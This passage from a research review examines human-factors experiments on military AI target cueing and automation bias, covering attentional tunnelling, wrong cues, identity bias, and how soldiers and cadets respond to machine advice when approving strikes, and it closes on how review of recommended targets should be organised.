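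Later work links tunnelling to how reliable the cue is. Yeh and Wickens described an experiment in *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (2000) and published it in full in 2001. Sixteen military personnel searched for camouflaged targets from a simulated drone, which half of them steered themselves. The cues were right either every time or 75 per cent of the time. Less reliable cues helped less with the expected targets, but they also drew less attention away from the unexpected ones. When the cues were reliable, people depended on them more if the imagery was more realistic, although added scenery is no evidence that a cue is right.

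An upgrade that improves a detector's cues may reduce what users notice without a cue. This is consistent with Chen and Terrence's earlier finding that students noticed fewer civilians when perfect cues pointed to hostile figures. A test of the detector alone would show the improvement in the cues but miss any such effect on users' attention.

The evidence for tunnelling is less consistent than people often assume. Warden ran three experiments in which a total of 120 participants searched on a desktop screen, in a headset and in virtual reality for a routine target, which sometimes had a cue, and a rarer, more important one, which never did. In all three, people missed the important target somewhat more often when the routine one had a cue, but the difference was not statistically significant, even with the data pooled. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1 percentage point fewer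 misses to 10 points more. At least for Warden's tasks, that rules out an effect as large as the 19 points in the tank experiment, but not one that would matter a great deal if people missed a family.

### When the arrow is wrong

Warden and colleagues (2023) tested what people do when a cue leads to the wrong object. Fifty-six psychology students wearing headsets searched among 48 toy-brick objects on a shelf, a table and the floor. Before each search, they studied a picture of the target for five seconds. They searched either unaided or with one of three cues: an arrow that kept pointing to the object as the head turned, an overhead map with the object highlighted, or a picture of the target that stayed in view but didn't show its location.

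The cues were always right for half the students, while 17 per cent were wrong for the other half. When a cue was wrong, the real target was missing and the arrow or map led to a lookalike. The correct response was then to select a plain blue block, which meant "not here". The experimenters had warned this group that the aids might not be perfectly reliable.

| | Arrow | Picture of the target |
|---|---|---|
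| Correct answers when the cue was right | 89% | 80% |
| Correct answers when the cue was wrong | 13% | 43% |
| Average time to a wrong answer when the cue was wrong | 11 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Average time to a correct answer when the cue was wrong | 41 seconds | 52 seconds |

Without any cue, the students were right 65 per cent of the time. The map produced nearly the same pattern as the arrow. When the cue was wrong, the difference between the arrow and the picture had a Cohen's d of 2.59. Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and by convention 0.8 counts as large.

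The gap probably arose in the final check. Students with the picture could compare it directly with the object in front of them. Those with the arrow had to rely on a memory that was several seconds old, and the arrow had already pointed to an answer. Students who caught a wrong arrow took almost four times as long as those who didn't, which supports this explanation.

Overall accuracy doesn't show how often users err when the cue is wrong. If 17 of every 100 cues were wrong, arrow users would get about 76 searches right and picture users about 74, so a buyer who looked only at the total would choose the faster arrow. But arrow users would err on about 15 of the 17 wrong cues, compared with about 10 for picture users. If a wrong answer can lead to an attack on the wrong vehicle, those five extra errors matter more than the two extra correct answers overall.

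The better choice also depends on how often cues are wrong. If people kept behaving in the same way, the picture would give higher total accuracy than the arrow once about 23 per cent of cues were wrong, and the arrow would be worse than no cue once about 32 per cent were wrong. These figures are rough because people would probably trust the arrow less if it were wrong more often. Still, many detectors that search for rare targets will produce a far higher share of wrong cues.

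An obvious remedy is to combine the two, using the arrow to find the object and a reference picture beside it to check what it is. The 2023 experiment did not test this combination, which applies mainly to objects with a known appearance. A reference picture cannot show whether a man carrying a pipe is a fighter or a civilian.

#### Two cues from one detector

Warden's dissertation tested a different combination, a coarse cue for the general direction and a precise one for the exact object. The pair helped most in the headset experiment, where the wearer could see only a small part of the scene through the display. People searched much faster with two cues than with one (d = 2.0) and made fewer errors (d = 0.62).

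When the cues were wrong, the pair led to slightly more errors than a single cue (d = 0.15, pooled over the three experiments), though most of the increase in errors already occurred with a single cue. Designers should still watch for this effect, because two symbols that agree can look like two separate pieces of evidence even when one detector drives both.

### When "look here" becomes "this is an enemy"

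A box can show only that a person is present, leaving the viewer to work out who it is. Reiner and colleagues (2017) tested whether viewers keep detection separate from identification. They gave 28 soldiers a detector that marked one identity, hostile or friendly, more often than the other. The marks helped the soldiers detect people, but the soldiers' decision criterion shifted with the detector's bias. They needed less evidence to assign a marked person whichever identity the detector favoured.

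So the soldiers read a cue for location partly as a cue for identity. A detector can therefore influence identification even when the people who specified it believe they left that task entirely to humans. It can meet the requirement that "the system does not classify persons as hostile" while its pattern of marks still pushes soldiers towards judging people hostile.

Some of this shift is rational. Suppose a detector marks 90 per cent of hostile figures and 45 per cent of friendly ones (invented numbers). A mark then doubles the odds that a person is hostile. If half the people in a training exercise are hostile, two-thirds of the marked ones will be, and soldiers will reasonably learn that marked people are usually hostile. But if only one person in ten is hostile where they later serve, just 18 per cent of marked people will be. Soldiers who still assume that marked people are hostile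 will then be wrong about most of them.

Telling users about the bias may not solve the problem. Justin Hollands, a Canadian defence researcher who worked on automatic target detection, says in Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* that informed participants were more likely to identify targets in line with the bias. That could be a sensible use of the information or an overreaction to it. Determining which would require comparing the size of the shift with the shift that the detector's actual rates justify.

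Experts can shift their criterion too. Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) showed 12 expert radar-image analysts machine marks of differing reliability. When the marks were more reliable, the analysts found more targets but also raised more false alarms. Setter and colleagues concluded that reliability had changed the analysts' readiness to say "target" more than their ability to tell targets from other things.

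A designer who wants a neutral location cue should therefore measure separately how often the detector marks hostile, friendly and civilian figures, in the expected light and at the expected distances. If the rates differ much, the cue carries information about identity even without a label.

#### Adding a label and its uncertainty

Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, took the opposite approach by displaying both the identity estimate and its uncertainty. Their analysis covers 29 US soldiers in virtual reality, who watched a figure in camouflage walk towards them and decided whether it was friendly or hostile. Some of the uniforms mixed the two sides' patterns. In one condition the figure had only a box around it. In the other two, a gauge above the box showed how likely the figure was to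 be an enemy, either as a bar that filled up or as a row of ten dots. The gauge conveyed uncertainty by flickering between estimates, and it settled as the figure came closer.

The gauges did not change the overall error rate, but they seem to have changed which errors soldiers made. With only the box, soldiers were cautious about calling a clearly dressed figure an enemy, and Gardony and colleagues suggest that military training taught them to avoid friendly fire. The gauges removed that caution for figures that started far away. About 18 per cent of "enemy" calls on these figures were wrong with the box alone, compared with 39 per cent with the bar and 33 per cent with the dots.

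These percentages are uncertain, with overlapping plausible ranges of 6 to 34 per cent for the box and 20 to 47 per cent for the dots. The apparently higher percentage for the dots is still worrying, because a wrong "enemy" call is the error that leads soldiers to kill friendly troops. Soldiers answered after 3.3 seconds on average, so they probably often read the gauge for a distant figure while it was still at its least accurate.

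The experiment doesn't settle whether showing uncertainty is a good idea, because the gauges added a friend-or-foe estimate and its uncertainty at the same time, and no group saw a plain "enemy" label. A plain label might have done more harm than the flickering gauge. Gardony and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe on computer aids like those radiologists use, in which a graded display of the software's confidence reduced tunnelling. Uncertainty about whether anything is there may be easier to use than uncertainty about a person's identity.

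### Overlays, separate screens and softer markers

Overlaying a cue on the visor saves people from looking back and forth to a separate screen, but it adds clutter to their view of the scene. Yeh, Merlo and colleagues (2003), in *Head Up versus Head Down*, compared a helmet display with a hand-held screen. Reviewing this series of experiments, Warden and colleagues report that people found cued targets better with the overlay, but that the graphics made small uncued targets harder to detect. People were also more likely to follow a wrong cue on the overlay.

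Research on pilots points to a similar split between expected and unexpected events. *Allocation of Attention With Head-Up Displays* (Wickens and Ververs, 1998) reviews several studies in which pilots with flight data projected in front of the windscreen flew more accurately but were slower to notice an obstacle on the runway, such as an airliner taxiing onto it. In the paper's own, more realistic simulation, pilots were watching for other aircraft in the air and detected them better with the projected display than with instruments lower down.

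Wickens and Ververs also found that extra information on the display made pilots worse at noticing both instrument changes and other aircraft, and that dimming it made the effect on spotting aircraft smaller. For a cueing display, this would mean keeping unit names, ranges and old tracks faint until somebody needs them. The evidence is reasonably direct, although it comes from pilots in cruising flight.

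Another choice is whether the overlay stays attached to the object as the head turns or remains at a fixed place on the visor. Yeh and colleagues tried both in the experiment with the nuclear device. With graphics attached to the scene, participants noticed the device more often when it was near an uncued soldier, but the advantage was not significant near a cued tank. They were slower to give bearings and a little less accurate at telling friend from foe than with graphics fixed on the visor. A marker on top of a tank can hide the details that identify it, but that can explain at most part of this, since the comparison included soldiers with no marker on them. A safe marker would at least leave the object itself uncovered.

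#### Precise or coarse

Precise cues speed up search. In Warden's virtual-reality experiment, people made fewer errors with an arrow pointing to the exact object than with one that gave only the general direction (d = 0.50). They did especially badly with the coarse cues when the target was outside their field of view.

A coarse cue should leave more of the scene under inspection, but there is little evidence that it protects uncued people or objects. A better reason to use one is that the system's position estimate may be inexact. Warden and colleagues note that when objects are close together, a small alignment error can make an arrow point to the wrong one, so they spaced the objects out in their experiment. Vehicles in a car park are not spaced out this way, and a crisp box around the wrong one hides the system's inability to distinguish between them. A marker as large as the position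 error would at least include both vehicles, although none of these experiments tested that idea.

#### Boxes and glows

Some designers hope a gentler marker will capture less attention. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, an earlier study led by Gardony, compared a yellow box, a soft yellow glow and no marker. Forty male soldiers guarded a checkpoint in virtual reality and decided whether an approaching figure in camouflage was friendly or hostile. They also reported a civilian who appeared in one of four windows.

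The marker made almost no difference. Soldiers spotted the approaching figure equally quickly with and without it, and their identification errors did not differ. They reported the civilian in the window 87.5 per cent of the time. With the box, they waited until the figure was 25 metres away before deciding, compared with about 27.7 metres without a marker. This delay might reflect either more care or more hesitation.

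This is weak evidence that markers are harmless. The approaching figure had only four possible starting points, so soldiers hardly needed help to find it. The civilian moved slightly to attract attention and appeared in about 80 per cent of the trials, while the nuclear device had been rare. Each of the other civilians in the street had a one-in-three chance of getting a false marker, so at any moment three or four false markers appeared alongside the correct one, which gave soldiers good reason to ignore them all.

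Several soldiers said that the glow hurt their eyes, perhaps because its grainy rendering seemed to flicker, and they rated it more frustrating than having no marker. There was also a hint that it made tunnelling worse. With the glow, soldiers reported the civilian 90 per cent of the time when the civilian appeared on a timer, but 81 per cent when the civilian appeared only while they were looking at the approaching figure. Soft highlighting has worked well in still images, so it may suit satellite photographs better than moving street scenes.

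#### Where the cue sits, and getting back to the search

Experiments have produced conflicting results on where to place cues. In the experiment with 32 objects, people were 0.8 seconds faster with cues in the centre of the view than with cues about 15 degrees lower. In the experiment with 48 objects, moving the cues made no difference overall. In Warden's virtual-reality experiment, people were faster with the map in the lower position, where it covered less of the scene. A small symbol can probably go in the centre, but a map is better placed where it covers less of the scene.

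Returning the camera to its earlier position, as ATLAS can, has the least evidence, and none of the experiments here tested it. The idea is sensible because it addresses a problem soldiers had. Researchers could test it fairly simply by giving crews the same scenes with and without the function, then counting the stretches of ground they never search and the uncued people they miss there.

### From the simulator to a real crew

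The finding most likely to carry over is that people follow wrong cues. In all three of Warden's experiments, people made far more errors when the cue was wrong than when it was right (d = 1.10 to 1.64). The effect appeared on a flat screen, in a headset and in a moving virtual scene. It would probably persist in a vehicle, where people have more to do and less time.

The exact percentages generalise much less well. In the 2023 experiment, each of the 28 students with unreliable cues saw only two wrong arrows and two wrong pictures, so 13 and 43 per cent correspond to about 7 and 24 correct answers out of 56. These results are enough to show that the two cues differ, but not to predict how many wrong cues a trained analyst would catch.

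The experiment with the nuclear device found no evidence that military experience speeds up detection or changes how much a cue helps, but with eight military and eight civilian participants, it could have missed a small or moderate difference. The soldiers were better at remembering where targets had been, which might help them resume a search after an interruption.

Incentives can matter more than the marker. Between the two studies led by Gardony, the researchers added a points display and a small risk that a trial would end suddenly, and moved the far starting point from 100 metres to 75. The average decision time fell from 15.7 seconds to 3.3, and errors on the clearest uniforms rose from about 7 per cent to 27 per cent. Several things changed at once and the participants were different, so nobody can say which change was responsible. But the rise in errors is much larger than any overall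 difference the researchers found between markers, and real units have their own pressures to decide quickly.

Most of these experiments also present one real target at a time, in a session of an hour or two, whereas Maven's users may work a whole shift with a map full of yellow boxes. NUI Lab's *AR visual search and cognitive load* describes navy-funded sessions on how the number and placement of cues affect search, but a paper is still in preparation.

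A unit choosing a display therefore needs a trial with its own users, in scenes that include uncued friendly troops and civilians, some of them close to a cued object. The trial should compare how often users notice these uncued people with the cues on and off. Testers need roughly 100 observations in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 72 to 53 per cent, as in the tank experiment. For the same chance of detecting a fall from 72 to 67 per cent, they need about 1,300 in each condition, and more if the same few people supply most of them.

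## Approving or rejecting a recommended target: what experiments show

After examining a cued object, a reviewer must accept or reject the software's assessment of it. Experiments give mixed support to the view, held by many writers on military AI, that reviewers will approve almost anything a machine recommends. Some recent experiments suggest that military personnel trust machines less than they trust people, while in others participants abandoned correct decisions because a robot's advice contradicted them. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments differ in what participants could see, when the advice arrived and what the researchers counted as a mistake.

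### An AI adviser and an unidentified aircraft

In 2004, Mary Cummings examined automation bias in retargeting missiles in flight. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, list her paper among earlier work that covered only narrow groups or did not involve AI. For a broader test, they ran a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

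Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they made ten identifications with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer. An adviser then usually gave an opinion, and the participant could keep the first answer or change it. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in training. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, regardless of the description.

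People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the trials with advice. Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how this varied with people's background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. In their model, the chance of switching when the adviser was an AI rises from 20 per cent for people at the bottom of the index to a peak of 25 per cent, then falls to 16 per cent for people at the top. They liken this curve to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. On this account, complete beginners are wary of AI and people with a little knowledge trust it too much, while those who know more can tell when to question it.

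The curve shows how often people changed their answers, not how often they were wrong to do so. It combines responses to right and wrong advice, so the fall at the top could mean that knowledgeable people resisted bad advice or that they ignored good advice as well. The top end is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

#### When it makes sense to switch

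Whether someone should give way to an adviser depends on which of them is more accurate. Suppose the person is right with probability a and the adviser with probability r, and their errors are independent. If there are only two possible answers and the two disagree, the chance that the person is right is

a(1 − r) / [a(1 − r) + r(1 − a)]

When a person disagrees with a more accurate adviser, the person's chance of being right is below one half. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, or 53 per cent, when guessing would give 50. If someone that accurate disagrees with an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time, they have a 33 per cent chance of being right and should switch to the adviser's answer. Someone who is right 77 per cent of the time would have a 59 per cent chance and should keep their own answer.

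Participants could not know that the advice was no better than chance. Many had good reason to think that an extensively tested adviser would do better than they could, so some of the switching that looks like automation bias may have been a sensible response to what they had been told.

### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. To look for automation bias, they used only the easier trials, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

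| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all the trials counted | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of wrong-advice trials (adjusted by a statistical model) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected right AI advice, as a share of all the trials counted | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

The first two rows show the same errors as shares of different totals. According to the paper's description, the total for the first row is every trial in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, including trials in which the AI was right and following it could not be an error. The total for the second row is only the trials in which the AI was wrong. The second row, which is about twice as high, is therefore the better guide to how often a reviewer will accept a wrong recommendation.

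The third row has the same weakness. Cadets made 20 errors at a rate of 8.3 per cent, which implies that the AI was wrong in roughly 240 of their trials and right in about 275. If they rejected correct advice 229 times, they rejected more than 80 per cent of it, not 44 per cent. The same calculation for civilians gives nearly 90 per cent.

Those rates seem implausibly high, and the trial counts may help explain why. Each cadet had five easier trials, and an AI gave the advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, so there should have been about 520 cadet trials with AI advice. Since there were two possible answers and half the advice was wrong, the AI should have contradicted the cadet in only about 260 of them. The paper counts 516 such trials, and its civilian total is also about double the expected number.

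The totals may therefore include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, a cadet who was right and kept the same answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected right advice. The paper's finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias could then be largely a result of how the trials were counted. Including contradictions from the harder trials, in which participants often couldn't check the advice, would also explain the totals. Neither explanation would remove the gap between cadets and civilians in following wrong advice, because the researchers counted both groups in the same way. But the 44 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how often officers reject correct advice from a machine.

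#### Whether training explains the gap

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets better at judging when to rely on it, though they acknowledge that their study cannot prove this. The cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 39 per cent of the civilians' odds (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 19 to 81 per cent). The two groups therefore probably do differ, even though the cadets' rate is based on only 20 errors.

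Training is only one of many possible causes of the difference, because nobody assigned people at random to West Point or civilian life. The cadets were at an American academy and 72 per cent were men, while the civilians came from nine countries and 43 per cent were men. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets and before chatbots such as ChatGPT came into wide use. Kahn and colleagues argue that the time gap matters little because the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. That is reasonable for the task itself but less so for attitudes to AI advice.

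The most problematic difference between the groups is in skill. Cadets identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly and civilians 52 per cent. By the formula above, people with those scores should respond differently to the same adviser, even if they are equally good at judging how far to trust a machine. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, which did not predict who followed wrong advice. But a score out of five is a coarse measure of ability, so the adjustment probably does not fully account for the difference in skill.

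People's background in AI did not predict their errors in the model either, so there is little support for AI education as the cause. However, the model tested only for a straight-line relationship and could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier survey. The cadets may just have been less willing to change their minds. They switched in 6.5 per cent of trials across all types of advice, compared with 11.6 per cent for civilians. Someone who rarely changes their mind will accept bad advice less often, even if they are no better at recognising it. A stronger test would randomly assign some cadets to do the experiment before their AI training and the rest afterwards.

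Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when they read that it was still in training. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the description did not indicate how accurate the adviser was, so the result shows only that cadets responded to a claim about testing. In a real unit, a certificate from tests in a different climate could similarly raise approvals without making the software more accurate.

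The West Point study by Kahn and colleagues is new in that it compares future officers with civilians on the same task. Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but earlier researchers had tested soldiers and other military personnel with wrong or biased machine cues, and an Australian team tested cadets with wrong AI labels in 2024.

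### A replica targeting system in Israel

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky came much closer to a real approval decision in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In their project description, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, they suggested that people might defer to AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or might prefer human assessments because of AI's limitations and doubts about who would be accountable.

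*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a machine. The gap was especially clear when the strike would do a lot of harm to civilians, but it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The study found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that it is a single study with clear limitations.

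This finding is good evidence against the idea that military personnel automatically defer to a computer over a colleague. It is weaker evidence on whether they trust the computer too much, because that depends on how often the computer is right. Suppose half the recommendations from each source are right, and reviewers approve 80 in every 100 from officers and 70 in every 100 from the machine. They trust the machine less than the officers, but they still approve at least 20 wrong recommendations in every 100 it makes.

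For the same reason, a lower approval rate for the machine's recommendations is not necessarily evidence of algorithm aversion. If nobody has shown the reviewer that the machine is more reliable than the officers, hesitating before a strike that would kill many civilians is ordinary caution. The result may even mean that people examine a colleague's recommendation less critically than they should.

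#### Whether more detail makes approval safer

According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features, which show users some of the basis for a recommendation, reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. A commenter on Schneier's post writes that the second experiment displayed three points of source data with each strike scenario. The same commenter reports that participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, a problem that better software would not address.

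The gap between machine and human sources could shrink because people approved more of the machine's targets, fewer of the officers' targets, or both. Even if they approved more of the machine's targets, the extra trust was warranted only if those targets were correct. Source data can expose an error, for example by showing that the phone that led the software to a house was last active a month ago. It can also make a bad recommendation look well supported, particularly if the reviewer cannot check the data or see what the software left out.

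An experiment that attached explanations to both right and wrong recommendations could show whether explanations help reviewers tell the two apart or only make them more willing to approve. If explanations raised approval of right recommendations from 60 to 80 per cent and approval of wrong ones from 30 to 50 per cent, reviewers would be more willing to approve but hardly any better at telling right from wrong, with sensitivity (d′) rising from 0.78 to 0.84. A useful explanation would raise approval of right recommendations while lowering approval of wrong ones, or at least leaving it unchanged.

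Romeo and Conti's 2025 review of research outside the military, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs prompt people to think critically about the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An army that buys explanation features to increase acceptance of its software could therefore achieve that goal but also approve more mistaken attacks.

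### Random advice from a robot

The clearest evidence of people trusting a machine too much comes from Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They framed the task as a drone operation and reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight grey images of places for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each image showing whether the place contained enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian.

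After participants answered, a humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. It had told them earlier that it could process images but could make mistakes, and that the decision was theirs. Participants then identified the target again and chose whether to fire a missile. They never learned whether they or the robot had been right.

In the first experiment, the 135 participants reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases when the robot disagreed, and almost never when it agreed. Their first answers were right 72 per cent of the time, but after the robot disagreed, accuracy fell to 54 per cent, not much better than guessing. Whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen made no difference. In a second experiment with virtual robots, people again reversed most of their decisions when the robot disagreed.

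Participants evidently had some sense of when they had made a mistake, however, and did not follow the robot blindly. The published figures imply that when the robot disagreed, they abandoned about 53 per cent of their right answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones, assuming their first answers were equally accurate whether or not it disagreed. Those who kept their first answer had been more confident in it (66 on a scale of 100) than those who gave way (49). Participants were also less likely to give way if they had first identified civilians rather than enemies, which offers a little protection against the worst error, mistaking civilians for enemies.

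Was this automation bias? The robot's opinion was worthless, so people clearly gave it too much weight. But their only evidence against it was a fading memory, and they had no record of the robot's performance. Changing their minds would have been right if the robot had been more than 72 per cent accurate. They were wrong to assume such accuracy without evidence, and those who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to do so. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to model how armed forces identify targets, but it does resemble one real situation, in which a reviewer has glimpsed something, can't look again and receives a conflicting assessment from a machine.

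#### Advice about how much harm to accept

A recommendation to attack can also involve a judgement about how much harm to civilians is acceptable, which no one can determine from a picture. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 41 US military cadets worked for three months with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war, where sparing the civilians meant more deaths in total.

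When the assistant advised participants in writing to minimise total deaths, 49 per cent of those with a robot assistant and 48 per cent of those with a human one changed their choice. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, and 28 of the 30 participants who had changed their choice changed it again. About half of the 30 returned to their original choice.

Every cadet received advice, so the experiment can't show how many would have changed their answer just from being asked again. But the second round of changes suggests that how people weigh civilian lives can depend on whom they heard from last. If the same is true of real approvals, more strikes may be approved when the case for a strike is presented last than when the case against it is.

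### Labels on a shoot-or-not video

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment for the Australian Army in which trainee officers barely responded to labels like those that image-recognition software produces. The 81 trainees had to protect a patrol with a remotely operated gun, using a mouse to aim and fire at people in 20-second videos. Somebody came into view holding either a weapon or a camera or phone. The trainees' orders allowed them to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some of the videos had labels, and half of those labels were wrong.

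The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether trainees made the right decision. In the first round, with 54 trainees and clear video, they were right 79 per cent of the time with correct labels, 78 per cent with no labels and 76 per cent with wrong labels. The researchers wondered whether people had ignored the labels because they could see perfectly well without them, so they blurred the video for a second round with 27 new trainees. This time the figures were 69 per cent with correct labels, 67 per cent with none and 72 per cent with wrong ones. (The paper assigns these percentages to one of its two sets of videos, but they average to its totals for both.)

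A result that is not statistically significant does not show that there was no effect, especially in the smaller round. For a person in military clothing carrying a rifle in the blurred video, the chance of a correct decision in the researchers' model was 87 per cent with a wrong label and 70 per cent with no label. Even that difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed effects large enough to matter.

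#### How often trainees shot someone unarmed

The paper concludes that trainees tended to hesitate before firing. It reports that in clear video they were right 96 per cent of the time when they should have held fire and 69 per cent of the time when they should have fired. But its own statistical model suggests the opposite. For a person in military clothing with a wrong label, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94 per cent if the person carried a rifle but only 32 per cent if they carried a camera. According to the model, trainees would shoot the person with the camera about two times in three, and about four times in five in the blurred video.

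The reported percentages make sense if 96 per cent is the share of decisions to hold fire that were right and 69 per cent is the share of shots that were right. On that reading, trainees shot about 42 per cent of the people carrying a camera or phone in the clear video and about 53 per cent in the blurred one. The researchers deliberately chose a camera with an unusual shape because soldiers meet unfamiliar objects. Trainees usually felt sure they had decided correctly, even when they hadn't.

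So people can ignore a machine completely and still make many mistaken attacks. A reliable "camera" label might have prevented some of these attacks, but half of the labels were wrong. That made them useless for choosing between two objects, so people were right to ignore them.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues give further reasons for the lack of effect. The researchers had warned trainees that labels could be wrong, and people generally prefer what they see for themselves to second-hand information. Many trainees also said that they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first error. That was sensible here, but with software that is right 95 per cent of the time, it would mean distrusting labels that are usually correct. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest making the labels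 80 per cent accurate in future experiments, which would give people a reason to use them and show whether trust recovers after a mistake.

### Why the results differ

| Study | When the machine's view arrived | What participants could check it against | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | After their own answer | Visible parts of the aircraft | People switched in 23% of trials with advice from an AI or a human |
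| Kahn and colleagues | After their own answer | Visible parts of the aircraft | Cadets followed about 8% of wrong AI advice |
| Holbrook and colleagues | After their own answer | Memory of a brief image | People reversed 58% of identifications when the robot disagreed |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Before their decision | The details supplied with the target | People approved fewer strikes when the source was a machine |
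| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Together with the video | The video itself | Labels had no significant effect |

The largest contrast in these results probably comes from how much people could check for themselves. Holbrook's participants gave up about half of their right answers when a machine contradicted them and they had nothing left to look at. The West Point cadets, who could study the wings and tail, followed roughly one piece of wrong advice in twelve. The participants and advisers also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive, but Horowitz and Kahn found a similar pattern within a single experiment, where people switched more often in the harder trials, which hid more of the aircraft.

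Extra time may help only if the reviewer has something to examine. Holbrook's participants had unlimited time to think, but it did not protect them from automation bias. Some of the Australian trainees found the 20-second videos slow, and the researchers suspect that the lack of urgency made them rely less on the labels. A reviewer with ten seconds and a clear picture might do better than one with ten minutes and only a set of coordinates, although none of these experiments compared the two.

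The order of events matters when applying these results. In three of the five studies in the table, participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, and they may then have stuck to it out of confidence or consistency. In a system like Maven, the software usually gives its answer first. The students who followed a wrong arrow to a lookalike also saw the machine's answer first, and they caught the error only 13 per cent of the time. The West Point figure could therefore be too optimistic for systems like Maven. A direct test would give all participants the same pictures and advice but randomly choose who had to record an opinion beforehand.

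High stakes are not a reliable safeguard against deferring to a machine. The Israeli participants became warier of the machine as expected civilian harm rose, but a reminder about dead children did not stop Holbrook's participants from deferring to a robot. High stakes may also increase reliance on a machine. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", an idea they trace to a 2006 paper by Cummings, in which people rely on a machine because it lets them share the blame if things go wrong. Participants in a simulation have little real blame to share, so none of these experiments can show how strong that temptation is.

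Most of these experiments also used an artificial setup in which the machine was right only half the time. The best response to such a machine is to ignore it. This setup makes it easy to count how often people follow bad advice, but hard to tell whether they would recognise and use good advice. Researchers also can't measure calibrated trust if the machine's accuracy never changes and participants never find out what it is.

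#### Errors that these designs cannot detect

All of these studies record what people decide when presented with a target or a question, so they can detect commission errors but not omission errors. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own experiment. In the trials without advice, participants gave one answer and moved on, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the absence of a warning had made anyone less careful.

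The experiments in the table leave out a large part of the risk in approving targets. If a reviewer correctly accepted a rocket launcher but missed an unflagged ambulance behind it, every experiment would either score that approval as correct or not include the ambulance.

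## Organising the check: time, workload and independent evidence

A reviewer who has confirmed a rocket launcher needs time to keep looking, and a wide enough image, to notice an ambulance behind it that the system did not flag. The reviewer must also be able to stop the attack without expecting to suffer for it. If any of these conditions is missing, approval is close to a formality.

A June 2026 letter to Congress, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asks that a human approve every target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". How the unit responds when a reviewer refuses to approve a target matters just as much as time and information.

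Authority to refuse means that a refusal stands until new evidence arrives. Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves 5 per cent of bad targets, meaning those that nobody should attack. If staff send every refused target to another reviewer, up to three reviewers in total, about 14 per cent of the bad targets will eventually be approved.

Refusing a target can carry an informal penalty. If approval takes one click and refusal takes ten minutes of written justification, each refusal puts a reviewer with a full queue further behind. Ranking staff by the number of targets they clear also penalises refusal. Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would require records of target selections and protect whistleblowers, according to Developments Today's *New Legislation Targets Autonomous Weapons*. Whistleblower rules mainly help people who report abuses, and may do little for an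 analyst whose supervisor thinks they refuse too often and moves them to another job.

### The time budget

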